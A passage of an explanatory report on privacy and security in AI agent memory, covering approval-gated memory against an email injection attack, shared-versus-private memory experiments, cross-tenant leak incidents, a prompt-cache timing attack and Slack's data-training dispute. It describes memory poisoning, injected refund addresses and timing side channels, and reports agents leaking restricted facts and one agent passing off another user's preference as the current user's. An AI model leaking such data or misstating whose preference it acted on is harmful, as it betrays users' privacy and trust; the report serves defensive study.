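*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines approval with tracking. The main model sees only a placeholder for each memory from an outside source. A second model, which has no tools, searches the hidden text. Before the main model can read an entry or pass it to a sensitive tool, a person or another model must approve the exact wording, shown with its source. Jiang and colleagues proved that hidden text can influence the agent only through what the approval screen shows, and they checked the main steps of the proof by computer.

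The design was tested on the email attack with four models. With a simulated user who always decided correctly, no attacks succeeded and the agents completed 89 to 97 per cent of ordinary tasks. When each model approved its own entries, again no attacks succeeded, and completion was 83 to 93 per cent. With small, cheap models as approvers, completion was 71 to 87 per cent. With an undefended searchable memory, GPT-5.4 completed 99 per cent of tasks, ten percentage points more than with the simulated user, but 20 per cent of attacks succeeded.

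Even when the approver accepted everything, at most 10 per cent of attacks succeeded. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from hiding the text rather than from the approver's decisions. Jiang and colleagues did not test attacks designed to fool the approvers, or measure how well busy people would judge the requests. Dana might well approve a false refund address that appeared to come from a regular supplier.

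The system can pool approvals to reduce the number of requests. Once enough users have approved an entry in a shared collection, others can use it without being asked to approve it. In a simulation with 120 users, this saved each person 2.36 approvals, or 38 per cent. Pooling works best if users make mistakes independently. If they have all read the same altered help page, they may all approve the same false entry.

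## Private and shared memory compared in one experiment

Private memory keeps one user's mistakes from reaching other users, but it also prevents each user's assistant from learning from other users' experience. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at Amazon measured this tradeoff by giving the same tasks to AI agents with private, partly shared and global memory, and to agents using the team's own system, MIXUA, which combines all three.

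### Who may read an entry

For each memory entry e, let G(e) be everyone for whom it is valid and D(e) everyone who may safely see it. MIXUA requires the entry's audience to satisfy

Aud(e) ⊆ G(e) ∩ D(e)

The hotel group's clerks are outside G(e) for Dana's £200 refund limit and outside D(e) for Mr Lindqvist's name.

A lesson can also depend on the agent, which here means a particular model and the software that runs it. A warning about one agent's habits may be useless or misleading to another. MIXUA therefore makes each entry available to one user or all users, and to one agent or all agents. This gives four scopes, shown here with examples from the study.

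| Scope | Example entry |
|---|---|
| One user with one agent | The date format this user wants from the agent program OpenClaw, but not from other agents |
| One user | The file name and section order this user wants from every agent |
| One agent | A setting for building software that works for this agent and fails for the others |
| Everyone | In the programming language Dart, file operations already raise the right kind of error, so new code should pass it on |

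Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, learned the Dart lesson while running the model GPT-5.6 Sol for one user. In the next round, a different user had the same task, with Codex running GPT-5.6 Luna. That agent failed all three repeats with the same error when it had no memory, but passed all three when it had the lesson.

### Two separate writers

After each task, a language model splits the session record into a reusable part and a protected part. The reusable part contains lessons from the task, with identifying details replaced by general descriptions. The protected part contains facts about the user, including preferences. Two model calls then write the memory entries, and each receives only one part.

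The software labels each entry with the part of the session it came from, and entries from the protected part can go only into that user's own memory. The writer that receives the protected part, including Mr Lindqvist's name, therefore can't create a shared entry. But this works only if the first model divides the session correctly. If it leaves the name in the reusable part, the other writer could put it in the memory shared by all users.

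In one session, an agent opened a passport renewal form and copied the holder's name, birth date and address into its record. The splitting model kept only a general note about the form and a lesson about the programming problem. Two lessons from that session later reached other users without any of the form's details.

MIXUA can also review the whole store after each round. A model moves entries to wider or narrower scopes and merges duplicates, but it is not allowed to share a protected entry with other users.

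### The experiment

Wang and colleagues created five synthetic users and paired each with seven agents, making 35 combinations. The agents made 171 attempts in each of three rounds, mostly at programming and spreadsheet tasks from existing collections. Most tasks appeared again in later rounds, often with a different user or agent, so the researchers could tell whose experience had helped. They repeated the experiment three times.

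Their benchmark, CrossLearnBench, adds preferences and private facts to these tasks. Every user had four preferences for a short document that the agent wrote after each task: its file name, date format, section order and one kind of formatting to avoid. Users stated these only in the first round.

The researchers also left personal files with ordinary names in the agents' working folders. The files contained identifying details, such as a social security number, and facts about topics such as health and religion. Whether a fact counted as private depended on how a real person had answered a 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center. One user regarded 1 of the 14 topics as private and another regarded 12, so no fixed list of sensitive topics would have suited both.

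### What each kind of memory gained

The table shows second- and third-round gains in task pass rate over agents with no memory, in percentage points. The third column covers only tasks that were new to both the user and the agent.

| Memory | Gain in tasks passed | Gain when only other users with other agents had tried the task | Preferences kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11% |
| One user with one agent | +4.3 | +1.6 | 80% |
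| One user | +8.8 | +3.3 | 37% |
| One agent | +5.1 | +3.3 | 12% |
| Everyone | +11.5 | +8.9 | 11% |
| All four scopes, with review | +16.3 | +13.9 | 89% |

The amount of experience behind each memory probably explains most of the differences in tasks passed. In each round, one user with one agent made about 5 attempts, one user with all seven agents made about 34, and the whole group made 171. Agents using the global store followed no more user preferences than agents with no memory, because the store's writer received only the reusable part of each session.

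Agents with user-only memory followed only 37 per cent of preferences, although this type of memory should suit them, probably because task lessons crowded the preferences out. The software could show an agent at most 40,000 characters from a store, choosing the entries that best matched the task. A user's store held task lessons from all seven agents, and these nearly filled the allowance, leaving little room for preferences. A store for one user with one agent supplied only 23,000 characters, so both fitted. Keeping one store per user could also confuse the date formats that the user wanted from different agents, but date format was only one of the four preferences.

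MIXUA's results support this explanation. MIXUA puts most task lessons in the global store, and agents given only its user-level entries followed up to 91 per cent of preferences on new tasks.

### How much better than global memory?

MIXUA's lead of 4.8 points over global memory is partly due to its having more information and showing agents more text. When the researchers also gave the global store the protected part of each session, its gain rose to 13.2 points, although agents still kept only 15 per cent of preferences. When they limited MIXUA to about the same amount of text as the global store, its gain was 14.0 points. With similar information and similar amounts of text, MIXUA's lead in tasks passed was therefore less than one point, which is within the variation between repeats, but its advantage in preferences remained very large.

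MIXUA gained more than global memory in one of two tests on new tasks. In the first, the researchers stopped all learning after the third round and tested the agents on 20 tasks that none had seen. MIXUA with review gained 7.5 points and global memory gained 8.0. In a separate experiment, five users received random tasks over eight rounds while learning continued. On tasks nobody had tried before, MIXUA gained 10.1 points, global memory 5.5, and memory limited to one user and one agent 2.5.

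Part of MIXUA's gain may come from the preferences themselves. Repeating a user's preferences to an agent with an empty memory raised its pass rate on the 20 new tasks by 3.1 to 5.0 points, even though the tests did not check for those preferences.

Wang and colleagues also removed one scope at a time from the version without review. Removing the global scope reduced the gain in tasks passed from 15.3 to 9.0 points, and removing the user scope reduced it to 10.5. Removing either of the other two scopes made little difference.

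The memory scope limited to one user and one agent matters more when the user wants to keep a subject with a single agent. In a test of this case, users asked one agent not to share the details of a work project with their other agents. The details appeared in the memory shown to those other agents on 95 per cent of personal tasks without the scope, and still on 22 per cent with it.

MIXUA with review was also expensive, at about $3.43 per task, compared with $1.77 for global memory and $0.30 for no memory. A version in which a coding agent wrote the entries cost $1.22, gained 14.0 points and kept 86 per cent of preferences. These figures leave out the cost of splitting each session in two.

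### What leaked

Private facts planted in files almost never reached memory where they were forbidden. The researchers tested four versions of MIXUA, with two kinds of writer, each with and without review. Agents opened at least one planted file in 11 to 26 per cent of attempts. Three versions had no violations in about 18,000 checks each. The fourth, which used the coding agent as writer without review, had four violations, and adding review removed them. The main check searched for exact wording, and a language model checked for paraphrases in only a fifth of cases, so some reworded facts may have gone unnoticed.

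Preferences leaked more often, appearing in another user's memory in 0.9 to 4.8 per cent of checks, depending on the version. The rate for the version in the table was 3.6 per cent. The splitting model misplaced preferences more often than social security numbers, perhaps because a file name or date format can easily look like part of a task. A leaked date format does little harm, but a leaked refund limit could cause the kind of error measured in *No Attacker Needed*.

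The alternatives leaked more when their writers saw protected material. The leak rate was 5.5 per cent for global memory and 26.3 per cent for memory shared by all users of one agent.

### Twenty and a hundred users

Wang and colleagues also ran the random-task experiment with 20 and 100 users. The table shows gains over using no memory and the share of preferences that MIXUA kept.

| Users | Gain, global memory | Gain, MIXUA | Preferences kept, users who stated them | Preferences kept, all users |
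|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +7.8 | +8.9 | 89% | 89% |
| 20 | +8.7 | +10.9 | 82% | 74% |
| 100 | +7.3 | +5.8 | 78% | 45% |

Each row comes from a single run, and the differences in gain between MIXUA and global memory are not statistically significant. With 100 users, MIXUA did slightly worse than global memory and cost more per attempt ($3.39 compared with $1.96). These results give a provider that cares only about finishing tasks little reason to prefer MIXUA.

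All three runs had 480 attempts in total, so each user made about 96 in the smallest run and about 5 in the largest. Users in the largest run therefore had little to store in a private memory. Many of those 100 users had no task in the first round and so never stated their preferences. A real service with 20 times as many users would normally have many more tasks too. The experiment tests what happens when each user contributes less, and can't show whether pooling becomes more valuable as a service grows.

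Leaks of private facts stayed rare. The researchers found 2 in about 9,800 checks with 5 users, 3 in about 57,900 with 20, and none in about 268,000 with 100. Preference leaks stayed between 3.0 and 3.8 per cent.

### No scope for a tenant

MIXUA can store a memory for one user or for everyone, but not for a group. Storing Dana's £200 limit for her alone would keep it from her colleagues at the retailer, while storing it for everyone would mislead the hotel group's clerks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can't represent knowledge that belongs to a team, and leave group scopes for later work. Their experiment therefore doesn't directly test tenant-level learning, the design Microsoft chose for Copilot Tuning.

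*Collaborative Memory* (2025) describes a more flexible arrangement that divides memory into private and shared parts, with written policies determining which users and agents may read each shared entry. Every entry records which agents contributed to it, what resources they used and when, so the system can recheck permissions after they change. A policy could give the retailer's staff their own memory store, but somebody has to write and maintain that policy, whereas MIXUA's models assign each entry a scope.

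All users in the MIXUA study were synthetic and honest. Nobody tried to plant a false lesson in the global store, where it could have reached every user. MIXUA records where each entry came from, which could help an operator remove such a lesson, but the researchers did not test this.

### Other ways to share and check lessons

Three other systems share instructions or procedures but leave out at least some of the personal parts of a user's history. Ma and colleagues' SkillClaw sends everyone the same instructions after an overnight test. *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps session records with each user and sends only proposed changes to the instructions. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShareMem, which shares procedures but looks up preferences only in the current user's memory.

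| System | What it shares | How it checks an entry | Gain, in percentage points | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillClaw, by Ma and colleagues | The same instructions for everyone | Runs the old and new versions on recent tasks | 6.3 to 11.8 | The service on its first day |
| FederatedSkill, by Yang and colleagues | Changes to instructions, adapted for each user | An AI agent considers the task result and how well the change suits the user's model | 3.0 to 8.4 | Each user learning alone |
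| ShareMem, by Hu and colleagues | Procedures without preference values | A model edits the user's own notes, then a second step merges accepted changes into the shared store | 0.2 to 4.1 | Private memory |

The gains come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. SkillClaw's gains are the hardest to interpret. Ma and colleagues ran it for six days with eight simulated users but had no comparison group that learned without sharing, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

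Some of the improvement may also be due to chance. The score for safety tasks rose from 24 to 32 per cent after a night when SkillClaw added no new instructions and only retested the existing ones. Part of the gain in search tasks also came from retesting unchanged instructions. The test is too noisy to guarantee that the instructions never get worse, as Ma and colleagues suggest it does.

The clearest improvements came from simple procedures that many users needed. In creative tasks, SkillClaw accepted only one change, an instruction for agents to check their working folder for the right files before starting. The score then rose from 11.6 to 21.8 per cent. Like Dana's point about dashes, this kind of lesson is useful to almost anyone with the same tools.

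### Different instructions for different users

In FederatedSkill, a server receives proposed changes from three users' agents and prepares a separate library of instructions for each. On five kinds of task, the separate libraries raised success rates by 9.8 to 12.2 points compared with a single set of instructions for all three. The agents ran different models, and a procedure written for one did not always suit another.

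Keeping the session records private reduced exposure but did not eliminate it. Yang and colleagues looked for 1,123 sensitive details from the sessions. About 5 per cent appeared in the changes sent to the server, compared with 52 per cent in ordinary summaries of the same sessions. The updates that the server sent back contained 0.09 per cent, although 3.1 per cent had accumulated in the libraries by the last round. These figures come from one set of tasks and carry no mathematical guarantee like the one Google gives for its keyboard.

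A shared instruction could also make an agent perform worse. One agent had written a table of the field names used in several kinds of data, such as retail and university records, and the server passed it to an agent running Kimi K2.5. When that agent received a task about data-centre hardware, which the table did not cover, it used generic field names and failed. Another agent, running Qwen3.6-Plus, had not received the table and passed after reading the correct names in the task. Yang and colleagues assumed that every participant was trustworthy, so their test does not cover deliberately harmful changes.

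### When another user's experience helps

ShareMem separates a procedure from the personal choices within it. A shared note on ordering a drink includes a step to check the customer's preferred temperature, but leaves out what another customer chose. The agent then looks for the preference in the current user's memory.

Hu and colleagues also tried sharing the preferences themselves. They labelled each one with its owner and told the agents not to use other people's choices in place of the current user's. On both sets of tasks with preferences, all four models had lower average success than with ShareMem. In one case, the current user wanted extra ice in a milk tea, but the agent ordered it hot, as another user had done, and described this as the current user's preference. A language model confirmed this kind of misuse in about 3.4 per cent of the failed tasks in which agents saw other people's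 preferences.

ShareMem's benefit depended on how much relevant experience the current user's agent already had. In web-browsing tests with the model Qwen 3.6-27B, Hu and colleagues kept the tasks the same but changed how they divided past experience among 20 simulated users. When users had no experience of the website in question, sharing raised the percentage of correct steps by 4.1 points over private memory. When they had relevant experience for half the tasks, the gain was 1.3 points. When they had it for almost every task, sharing made no useful difference (−0.1 points).

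The shrinkage formula for separately tuned models implies something similar. A provider could therefore give new users more shared lessons and rely more on private memory as they gain experience.

ShareMem's lead over private memory also depended on the quality of the shared experience. Most of the notes in these tests came from correct human demonstrations. When the researchers replaced all the demonstrations with agents' own attempts, including their errors, the lead fell from 4.7 points to 0.3. A live service would have to learn mainly from attempts like these.

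Filtering recovered some of the benefit. In another test, agents started with no memory and learned from their own attempts as they went. ShareMem led private memory by 0.7 points when it accepted any attempt with at least half its steps correct, and by 2.8 points when it required at least 90 per cent, even though the stricter filter left it with 43 attempts to learn from instead of 192. But the benchmark supplied the correct steps for this filter, and a service learning from real customers would rarely have them.

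## How data crosses between tenants, and the isolation meant to stop it

A shared memory protects private entries only if the service checks who may see an entry every time it reads one. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested those checks on MemClaw, a live service that stores memory for many companies' AI agents. On 30 May 2026, the researchers found that an agent with a low trust level could read an entry belonging to another group of agents in the same company. The fault was fixed the next day. Some of the researchers work for the company that built MemClaw, so the test was not independent, but they reported the failure in detail.

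### The gateway test

A MemClaw tenant can divide its agents into groups. In Dana's example, the retailer's support agents might form one group and its finance agents another. An entry can be open to one agent, one group or the whole tenant. Each agent also has a trust level. At level 1 it can write only within its own group, and at level 2 it can also read other groups' entries.

Requests pass through a gateway, which works out the agent's identity from its access key and attaches that identity to the request. The gateway discards any identity the agent supplies, so an agent can't gain access by claiming to be another one. The agent can then search for entries by meaning or fetch a single entry by the identifier MemClaw gave it.

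The fault was in how MemClaw fetched entries by identifier. When a level-1 agent asked for an entry from another group, MemClaw returned it. The gateway had identified the agent correctly, but the code that fetched entries checked only that the agent and the entry belonged to the same tenant, not the agent's group, its trust level or the entry's scope. With the right identifier, Dana's support assistant could have read a finance agent's note about planned redundancies. Identifiers are weak protection because they can easily end up in logs or in messages between agents.

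After the fix, the researchers ran 96 more fetches across four groups. Level-1 agents got none of the 36 entries they requested from other groups, and level-2 agents got all 36 they were entitled to read. Agents could still fetch entries from their own group. A refused request now gets a "not found" response, so it doesn't reveal that the entry exists. Zero leaks in 36 requests is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent, but a missing check usually lets every request through, so the retest is stronger evidence than that range suggests.

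In a larger test, one agent in each of four groups of six wrote a secret for its group and another for itself alone. All 24 agents then looked for all eight secrets. Search returned the secret in 72 of the 164 cases where it should have been hidden, and missed it in 4 of the 28 cases where it should have appeared. In a separate test, search returned none of 80 entries to agents in other groups. The paper doesn't explain why the two results differ or report a fix for search.

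With a tenant-wide key, the larger test also fetched all 164 forbidden secrets by identifier. In MemClaw, this key is meant to open everything the tenant owns, so a developer who gives it to ordinary agents removes the boundaries between groups.

The paper states that MemClaw rejects one tenant's requests for another's data, but the researchers ran all their tests inside one tenant, so they didn't test this. Their results show that a service can have the right rule and still fail to apply it on one route.

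### Four ways to keep tenants apart

Tenant isolation can depend on the application, the database, the storage layout or the machines. The table lists four designs from weakest to strongest, each with one mistake that would break it.

| Design | A mistake that breaks it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The application filters each query by tenant | One route has no filter, or trusts an identity supplied by the caller | Cheap to run, but developers must test every new route |
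| The database enforces the rule on every row | The application connects through an account that is exempt from the rule | Someone must write and maintain rules for every table, and some queries become slower |
| Each tenant has its own store | The service sends a request to the wrong store | More stores to upgrade, back up and monitor |
| Each tenant has its own computing and encryption keys | A shared administrative tool can use every tenant's keys | Idle machines, and data that nobody can recover if its key is lost |

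The first design keeps every tenant's entries in one store, and the application adds a filter, such as "only the retailer's entries", to each search. Vectorize's *Per-User Memory for AI Products* (2026) warns that such a store leaks as soon as a developer forgets the filter or gets it wrong. Vectorize sells a memory product with separate stores, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but MemClaw's fetching fault was a real example. The filter also depends on correctly identifying the caller. Each request in the *memorywire* format includes the identity of the agent it is for, so a service using the format must verify that the caller is that agent.

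Some services search every tenant's entries first and then remove those the user isn't allowed to see, which causes two problems. Suppose 100 tenants have equally relevant entries and the search keeps the best ten. On average, only 0.1 of those ten will belong to the retailer, so Dana will usually get nothing. The application also handles other tenants' text, which could end up in a log or an error report. Filtering before the search avoids both problems.

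Developers are less likely to forget a filter if a single layer applies it for all agents. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) presents such a layer. The layer lets an agent see a memory only if the agent owns it or the memory is labeled "shared", and it treats memories with missing or malformed labels as private. In 450 trials with every memory set to private, no agent saw another's memory.

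The rule works only if the layer has identified the right user. During development, Lum and Zhang found that using an agent's identifier in place of the user's mixed up users' memories when several trials ran at once. The finished system first looks for a user identifier in the request. If there is none, it uses the most recently registered session. On a busy service, that session could belong to someone else, so refusing the request would be safer.

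The second design moves the rule into the database. With row-level security, the database adds the tenant condition to every query, even if a programmer has left it out. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, recommends this over filtering results after a search. But databases usually exempt some accounts; in PostgreSQL, for example, the account that owns a table is exempt by default. An application may also reuse a database connection that is still set to the previous request's tenant, in which case the database applies that tenant's condition to the new request.

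If each tenant has a separate store, a badly written search can't return another tenant's entries because the store doesn't contain any. So and colleagues studied a mixed store of logins and found that none of 54 ways of writing and searching the notes prevented exposure, which ranged from 29 to 99.6 per cent of the apps that tasks required. Separate stores also mean that tenants' lessons are pooled only deliberately. For the hotel group to learn that the payment tool rejects dashes, someone or something has to copy that lesson out of the retailer's store.

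The strongest design also gives each tenant its own servers and encryption key. A fault in one tenant's server then can't mix its data with another's, but the provider loses much of the saving from sharing machines among customers. Encryption alone adds limited protection because the service has to decrypt an entry before a model can read it. A shared program that can use both companies' keys will decrypt the hotel group's note for Dana if it fetches that note for her.

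Providers can combine these designs. MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, traced leaks between synthetic users to searches over a pooled store. According to Lin and colleagues, it found that any of three fixes could block the leak: dividing the store, filtering by owner, or checking the owner of each result before the model sees it. The last check is useful even with separate stores because it can catch a request sent to the wrong one. If two checks each miss one leak in a thousand and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million, but they will fail together if both use the same wrong identity.

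### When derived data loses its owner

A service also creates data from what users type, such as summaries, extracted facts and lessons. Each item needs an owner and rules for who can see it, even though no user wrote it directly. *Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026) describes what happened when the open-source memory system Engram left out the owner.

In Deng's example, Alice wrote that she was meeting Mallory at 3pm at the Whitebridge. Engram saved the message under Alice's name, so other users couldn't read it. A language model later extracted the fact "Alice meets Mallory at the Whitebridge" from the message, but the program left the fact's owner field blank. Engram treated entries with no owner as system entries, which everyone could read. Bob could therefore find the fact by searching for Mallory, although he still couldn't open Alice's message.

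The fix was one line of code that copied the owner from the original message to the extracted fact. Deng found the bug before it exposed any outside user. It was worse than a forgotten filter in one respect, because the access check worked as written but read a wrong label. If a blank owner had meant "private", as a missing label does in Lum and Zhang's system, the same omission would have hidden Alice's fact from her instead of showing it to Bob.

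Copying the owner is enough when a fact has one source. A summary may have several. If summary *s* uses entries *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, the safe default is

Aud(*s*) ⊆ Aud(*e*₁) ∩ … ∩ Aud(*e*ₙ)

so that only people who could read every source can read the summary. Suppose a summary of refund problems draws on Dana's note, which only the retailer's staff may read, and on a clerk's note, which only the hotel group's staff may read. Nobody belongs to both audiences, so neither company should receive the summary.

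Pooled learning has to depart from this default, since its purpose is to give people lessons from sources they can't read. The service must therefore check separately that a lesson no longer contains anything private. Lin and colleagues call for such a check on summaries, covering the access policy and every entry that contributed. A record of sources helps with this check, and MemClaw correctly traced all 50 test chains of four linked entries back to their writers. But the record shows only where an entry came from, and the service still has to use it when deciding who may read the result.

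A memory system usually makes text searchable by turning it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may copy the same information into summaries, embeddings and caches. If Dana's manager restricts her note to the refund team, the service has to track those copies and apply the same restriction to each one.

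### Leaks through ranking and duplicate checks

Deng also found that private entries could affect what other people saw, even when none of the entries' text appeared. Engram ranked everyone's entries together before removing Bob's from Alice's results, so what Bob had written could affect the scores and order of her results. If Bob's entries filled the list of candidates, Alice could get no results, even when one of her own entries matched. Engram now removes other users' entries before ranking.

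The duplicate check had a similar fault. When Bob saved a note, Engram compared its embedding with those of everyone's notes and didn't store it if it was very similar to an existing one. If the existing note was Alice's, Bob received a confirmation but couldn't find his note afterwards, so he could test guesses about what she had written. For example, a hotel clerk could save "The retailer is closing its Leeds shop" and check whether the note had been stored.

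A clean-up step in Engram could do more damage. It compared all stored entries, and when two were nearly identical it hid the one with the lower importance score, even if they belonged to different users. One tenant's high-scoring entries could gradually hide another tenant's similar notes. Engram now skips pairs with different owners but can still merge entries that belong to the system.

These findings come from one developer's audit of one system, and Deng states that Engram is meant for a single tenant. Engram also has a known weakness, left in by design, that lets anyone who learns the identifier of a shared pattern have it hidden from every user. Deng has built an optional rule that requires several users to agree first, but a company that needs strong separation would still have to add it to its live system.

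Testing only the visible results could easily miss such faults. In one of Deng's tests, Alice's results stayed in the correct order although 15 of Bob's entries had reached the ranking step. A separate test found them by inspecting that step. A provider should therefore place marked entries in one tenant's store and look for them at each stage of another tenant's requests.

### Caches and the ChatGPT incident of March 2023

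Some AI services keep a cache of past answers and reuse one when a new question means nearly the same as an old one. Suppose Dana asks why refunds keep failing, and the answer mentions Mr Lindqvist. If a hotel clerk then asks almost the same question, a cache that compares only the questions may return Dana's answer. The clerk would see Mr Lindqvist's name even if the memory store were perfectly isolated. tianpan.co recommends including the tenant's identifier in the key that the service uses to look up each cached answer, and checking for caches that a software framework has added without the developer noticing.

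According to OpenAI's account, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, a cache fault in March 2023 let some people see the titles of another active user's conversations in their chat history. They may also have seen the first message of another person's new conversation if both were active at about the same time.

ChatGPT kept user information in a cache and reached it over connections shared by many requests. On each connection, requests went into one queue and replies came back through another. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the queue, and the next request on that connection could receive it. This usually caused an error, but if the reply was the kind of data the next request expected, the server accepted it and showed it to the wrong person. The bug was in an open-source library, and a change OpenAI made that morning greatly increased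 the number of cancelled requests.

The same bug may have exposed payment details for 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not the full numbers. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. A filter on the original query would not have prevented this, because each query had asked for the right user's data.

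Even a cache that never returns another customer's text can leak information through response times. Model providers often save the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins the same way, so the later answer starts sooner. If customers share this cache, an attacker can submit a guess at someone else's prompt and measure the delay. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used such timings to test 17 providers, detected caching at eight, and found that seven of those, including OpenAI, shared a cache between customers. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. The attack can only confirm a guess, so it threatens short or predictable prompts more than long, unusual ones. Separate caches prevent it, but then tenants with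 the same standard instructions can't reuse each other's saved calculations.

### Faults in serving and faults in learning

On 4 June 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, found a bug in a connector that lets AI assistants read and change a customer's tasks. Asana said the bug could have exposed one organisation's information to connector users at others. It took the connector, which had launched on 1 May, offline and restored it on 17 June. Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. No attacker caused it. Asana published few technical details, so it is hard to say which kind of isolation would have stopped it.

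The ChatGPT and Asana incidents were faults in serving. The companies had stored the data correctly, but their software sent it to the wrong person. MemClaw's fetching fault was also a serving fault, because the entry had the right scope but the program didn't check it. Fixing such a fault stops further leaks through it, although people may keep what they have already seen.

Engram's fault occurred during learning, when the system saved a new entry without an owner and so made it available to the wrong users. Correcting the program would protect new entries, but an operator would also have to find and relabel any faulty ones the old version had saved. Relabelling would not work for a private fact memorised in a model's weights, because the fact isn't stored as a separate entry.

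A serving fault can also become a learning fault. Suppose the connector sends one of the retailer's tasks to the hotel group's assistant, and the assistant saves a summary of it. Because the hotel group owns the saved entry, every later access check will allow its staff to read it, even after the connector is fixed. A company investigating a leak through an AI connector therefore needs to search both its own access logs and the memories of the assistants that used the connector.

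### Can a model decide who may know what?

Some boundaries don't follow a company's structure. A manager may need to know that an employee is away from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could make such judgements when a team shares a system of AI agents. Its 265 scenarios include discharging a hospital patient and assigning software work. Each scenario marks which facts the task requires and who may see each fact. Nobody in the scenarios is malicious, and every task can be completed without a leak.

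In one arrangement, each person had an agent that could see only that person's information and had to ask the others for more. The table shows results for four of the eight models, which had strong instructions to protect privacy and no memory between steps.

| Model | Restricted facts that reached the wrong person | Unsuitable facts used or passed on | Required facts gathered | Runs with any leak or missing fact |
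|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.2% | 19.7% | 55.4% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.9% | 10.4% | 53.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.2% | 11.4% | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.1% | 11.9% | 69.4% | 79.6% |

The last column is a harsh measure because it counts a run as a failure if the agents leaked a single fact or missed something they needed. The first two columns count a fact as leaked if it leaked in any of three attempts. Even so, strong models with clear instructions passed about one restricted fact in ten to someone who should not have received it. They also failed to gather about a third or more of the facts they needed, so withholding more information would not be a complete solution.

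Most of the mistakes involved information that seemed relevant. When a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent could see everything, it almost never used personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2 per cent). It repeated 35.7 per cent of private details attached to a useful fact, such as the reason for an absence, and 42.9 per cent of facts that seemed relevant but should not have affected the decision. A model told to share only what helps with a refund might therefore leave out Dana's holiday plans but include Mr Lindqvist's name.

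With GPT-5.6 Sol, giving the agents a combination of private and shared memory raised the share of required facts they gathered by 14 to 25 percentage points. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong person's agents or memory also rose, from 15–28 per cent to 36–50 per cent, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. Messages between agents contained fewer unsuitable facts, partly because the agents could read the shared memory instead of asking one another, so a provider that monitored only messages would have concluded that privacy had improved.

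Gupta and colleagues also tried two filters on the single-agent system. The less costly one reduced the use of unsuitable facts from 24.8 to about 6 per cent, but the share of required facts gathered fell from 97.0 to 77.9 per cent. A small model trained for privacy did worse than the general models on both measures.

Even human reviewers agreed in only 80.6 per cent of cases with the benchmark's labels for who could see a fact. The scenarios involve colleagues within an organisation, so the results don't measure how often a model would send one company's data to another. But they do show that a prompt asking a model to protect privacy can't replace access control.

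### Which checks belong in code

Each request comes from one tenant and each private entry belongs to one, so a program can enforce the boundary between tenants by comparing the two exactly, without interpreting any text. The service should take the tenant from the signed-in account and refuse the request if it can't establish one. It should then check that tenant against each entry's owner before it searches, ranks or merges anything, and again just before text enters the model's prompt. If another tenant's entry never reaches the model, no request can make the model reveal it.

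Code should also decide who can see derived data. It can copy the owner when the data comes from one source, limit access to people who can see every source when there are several, treat unlabeled data as private, and include the tenant in each cache key. The same applies to groups a company has defined internally, like the support and finance agents in the MemClaw example. These rules can still have bugs, but developers can repeat a test and get the same answer.

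A rule that depends on what the text means, such as separating the point about dashes from Mr Lindqvist's name, needs a model. The model can draft the general lesson, but the draft should stay in the retailer's store until a separate check approves it for other companies. For a lesson that will reach every tenant, that check could include a search for known names and account numbers, followed by a person's review. This will miss some paraphrased secrets and slow down sharing. But if the model misses a private detail, the reviewer can correct the draft before anyone at the hotel group sees it.

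## What providers may learn from customers: contracts and law

Tenant isolation can stop data from crossing between customers by accident, but it doesn't prevent a provider from pooling data on purpose when its contract allows it. In May 2024, many customers of the workplace chat service Slack discovered that they had agreed to let it train models on their data. *Slack Updates AI Principles After Customer Data Training Uproar* (Devlin, 2024) traces the dispute to Corey Quinn, an executive at the DuckBill Group, who drew attention to the practice on X. At the time, Slack's *Privacy Principles* stated that the company's systems analysed customer data, including messages and files, to develop AI models.

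### Which models learned across workspaces

A Slack workspace belongs to one organisation, so it is roughly a tenant. Slack trained what it calls global models on activity from many workspaces. These models rank search results, recommend channels and emoji, and complete what a user is typing. In a blog post on 17 May 2024, Slack said the models learn from numerical data, such as the time of a channel's last message or how often two colleagues interact, and not from message content. Slack's generative features, such as channel summaries, use other companies' language models. Slack runs these on its own cloud infrastructure and said it did not train them on customer data.

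One feature can combine local and pooled learning. When Dana starts typing a search, Slack suggests phrases that are common in the retailer's own public messages. But the model that picks among the suggestions has learned from the choices of users everywhere, including the hotel group's clerks.

To opt out, a workspace owner had to email Slack with a specific subject line. Slack would then use the workspace's data only to improve that workspace. The workspace would keep every feature and still benefit from the global models, although those models might suit its habits slightly less well.

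Slack's customers objected mainly to being included by default. ITPro's *Slack refutes claims that customer data is used to train AI models* reports that many users wanted Slack to leave them out unless they agreed. An employee who disliked the practice couldn't opt out alone. One customer wrote on a forum that a company of 1,500 employees was discussing a move to Microsoft Teams, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site.

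Some people also believed that Slack trained its generative AI on their messages. Stanford University IT's *Slack's Data Privacy* (2024), a notice to the university's users, says this is wrong. But Slack's wording had encouraged the mistake by referring to "AI/ML models" without distinguishing between kinds, and Slack admitted that the principles had not been clear enough.

### How Slack's promises changed

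The technology news site The Stack confirms that Slack reworded the principles on 17 May 2024. The table compares the original wording with the May 2024 and 2026 versions.

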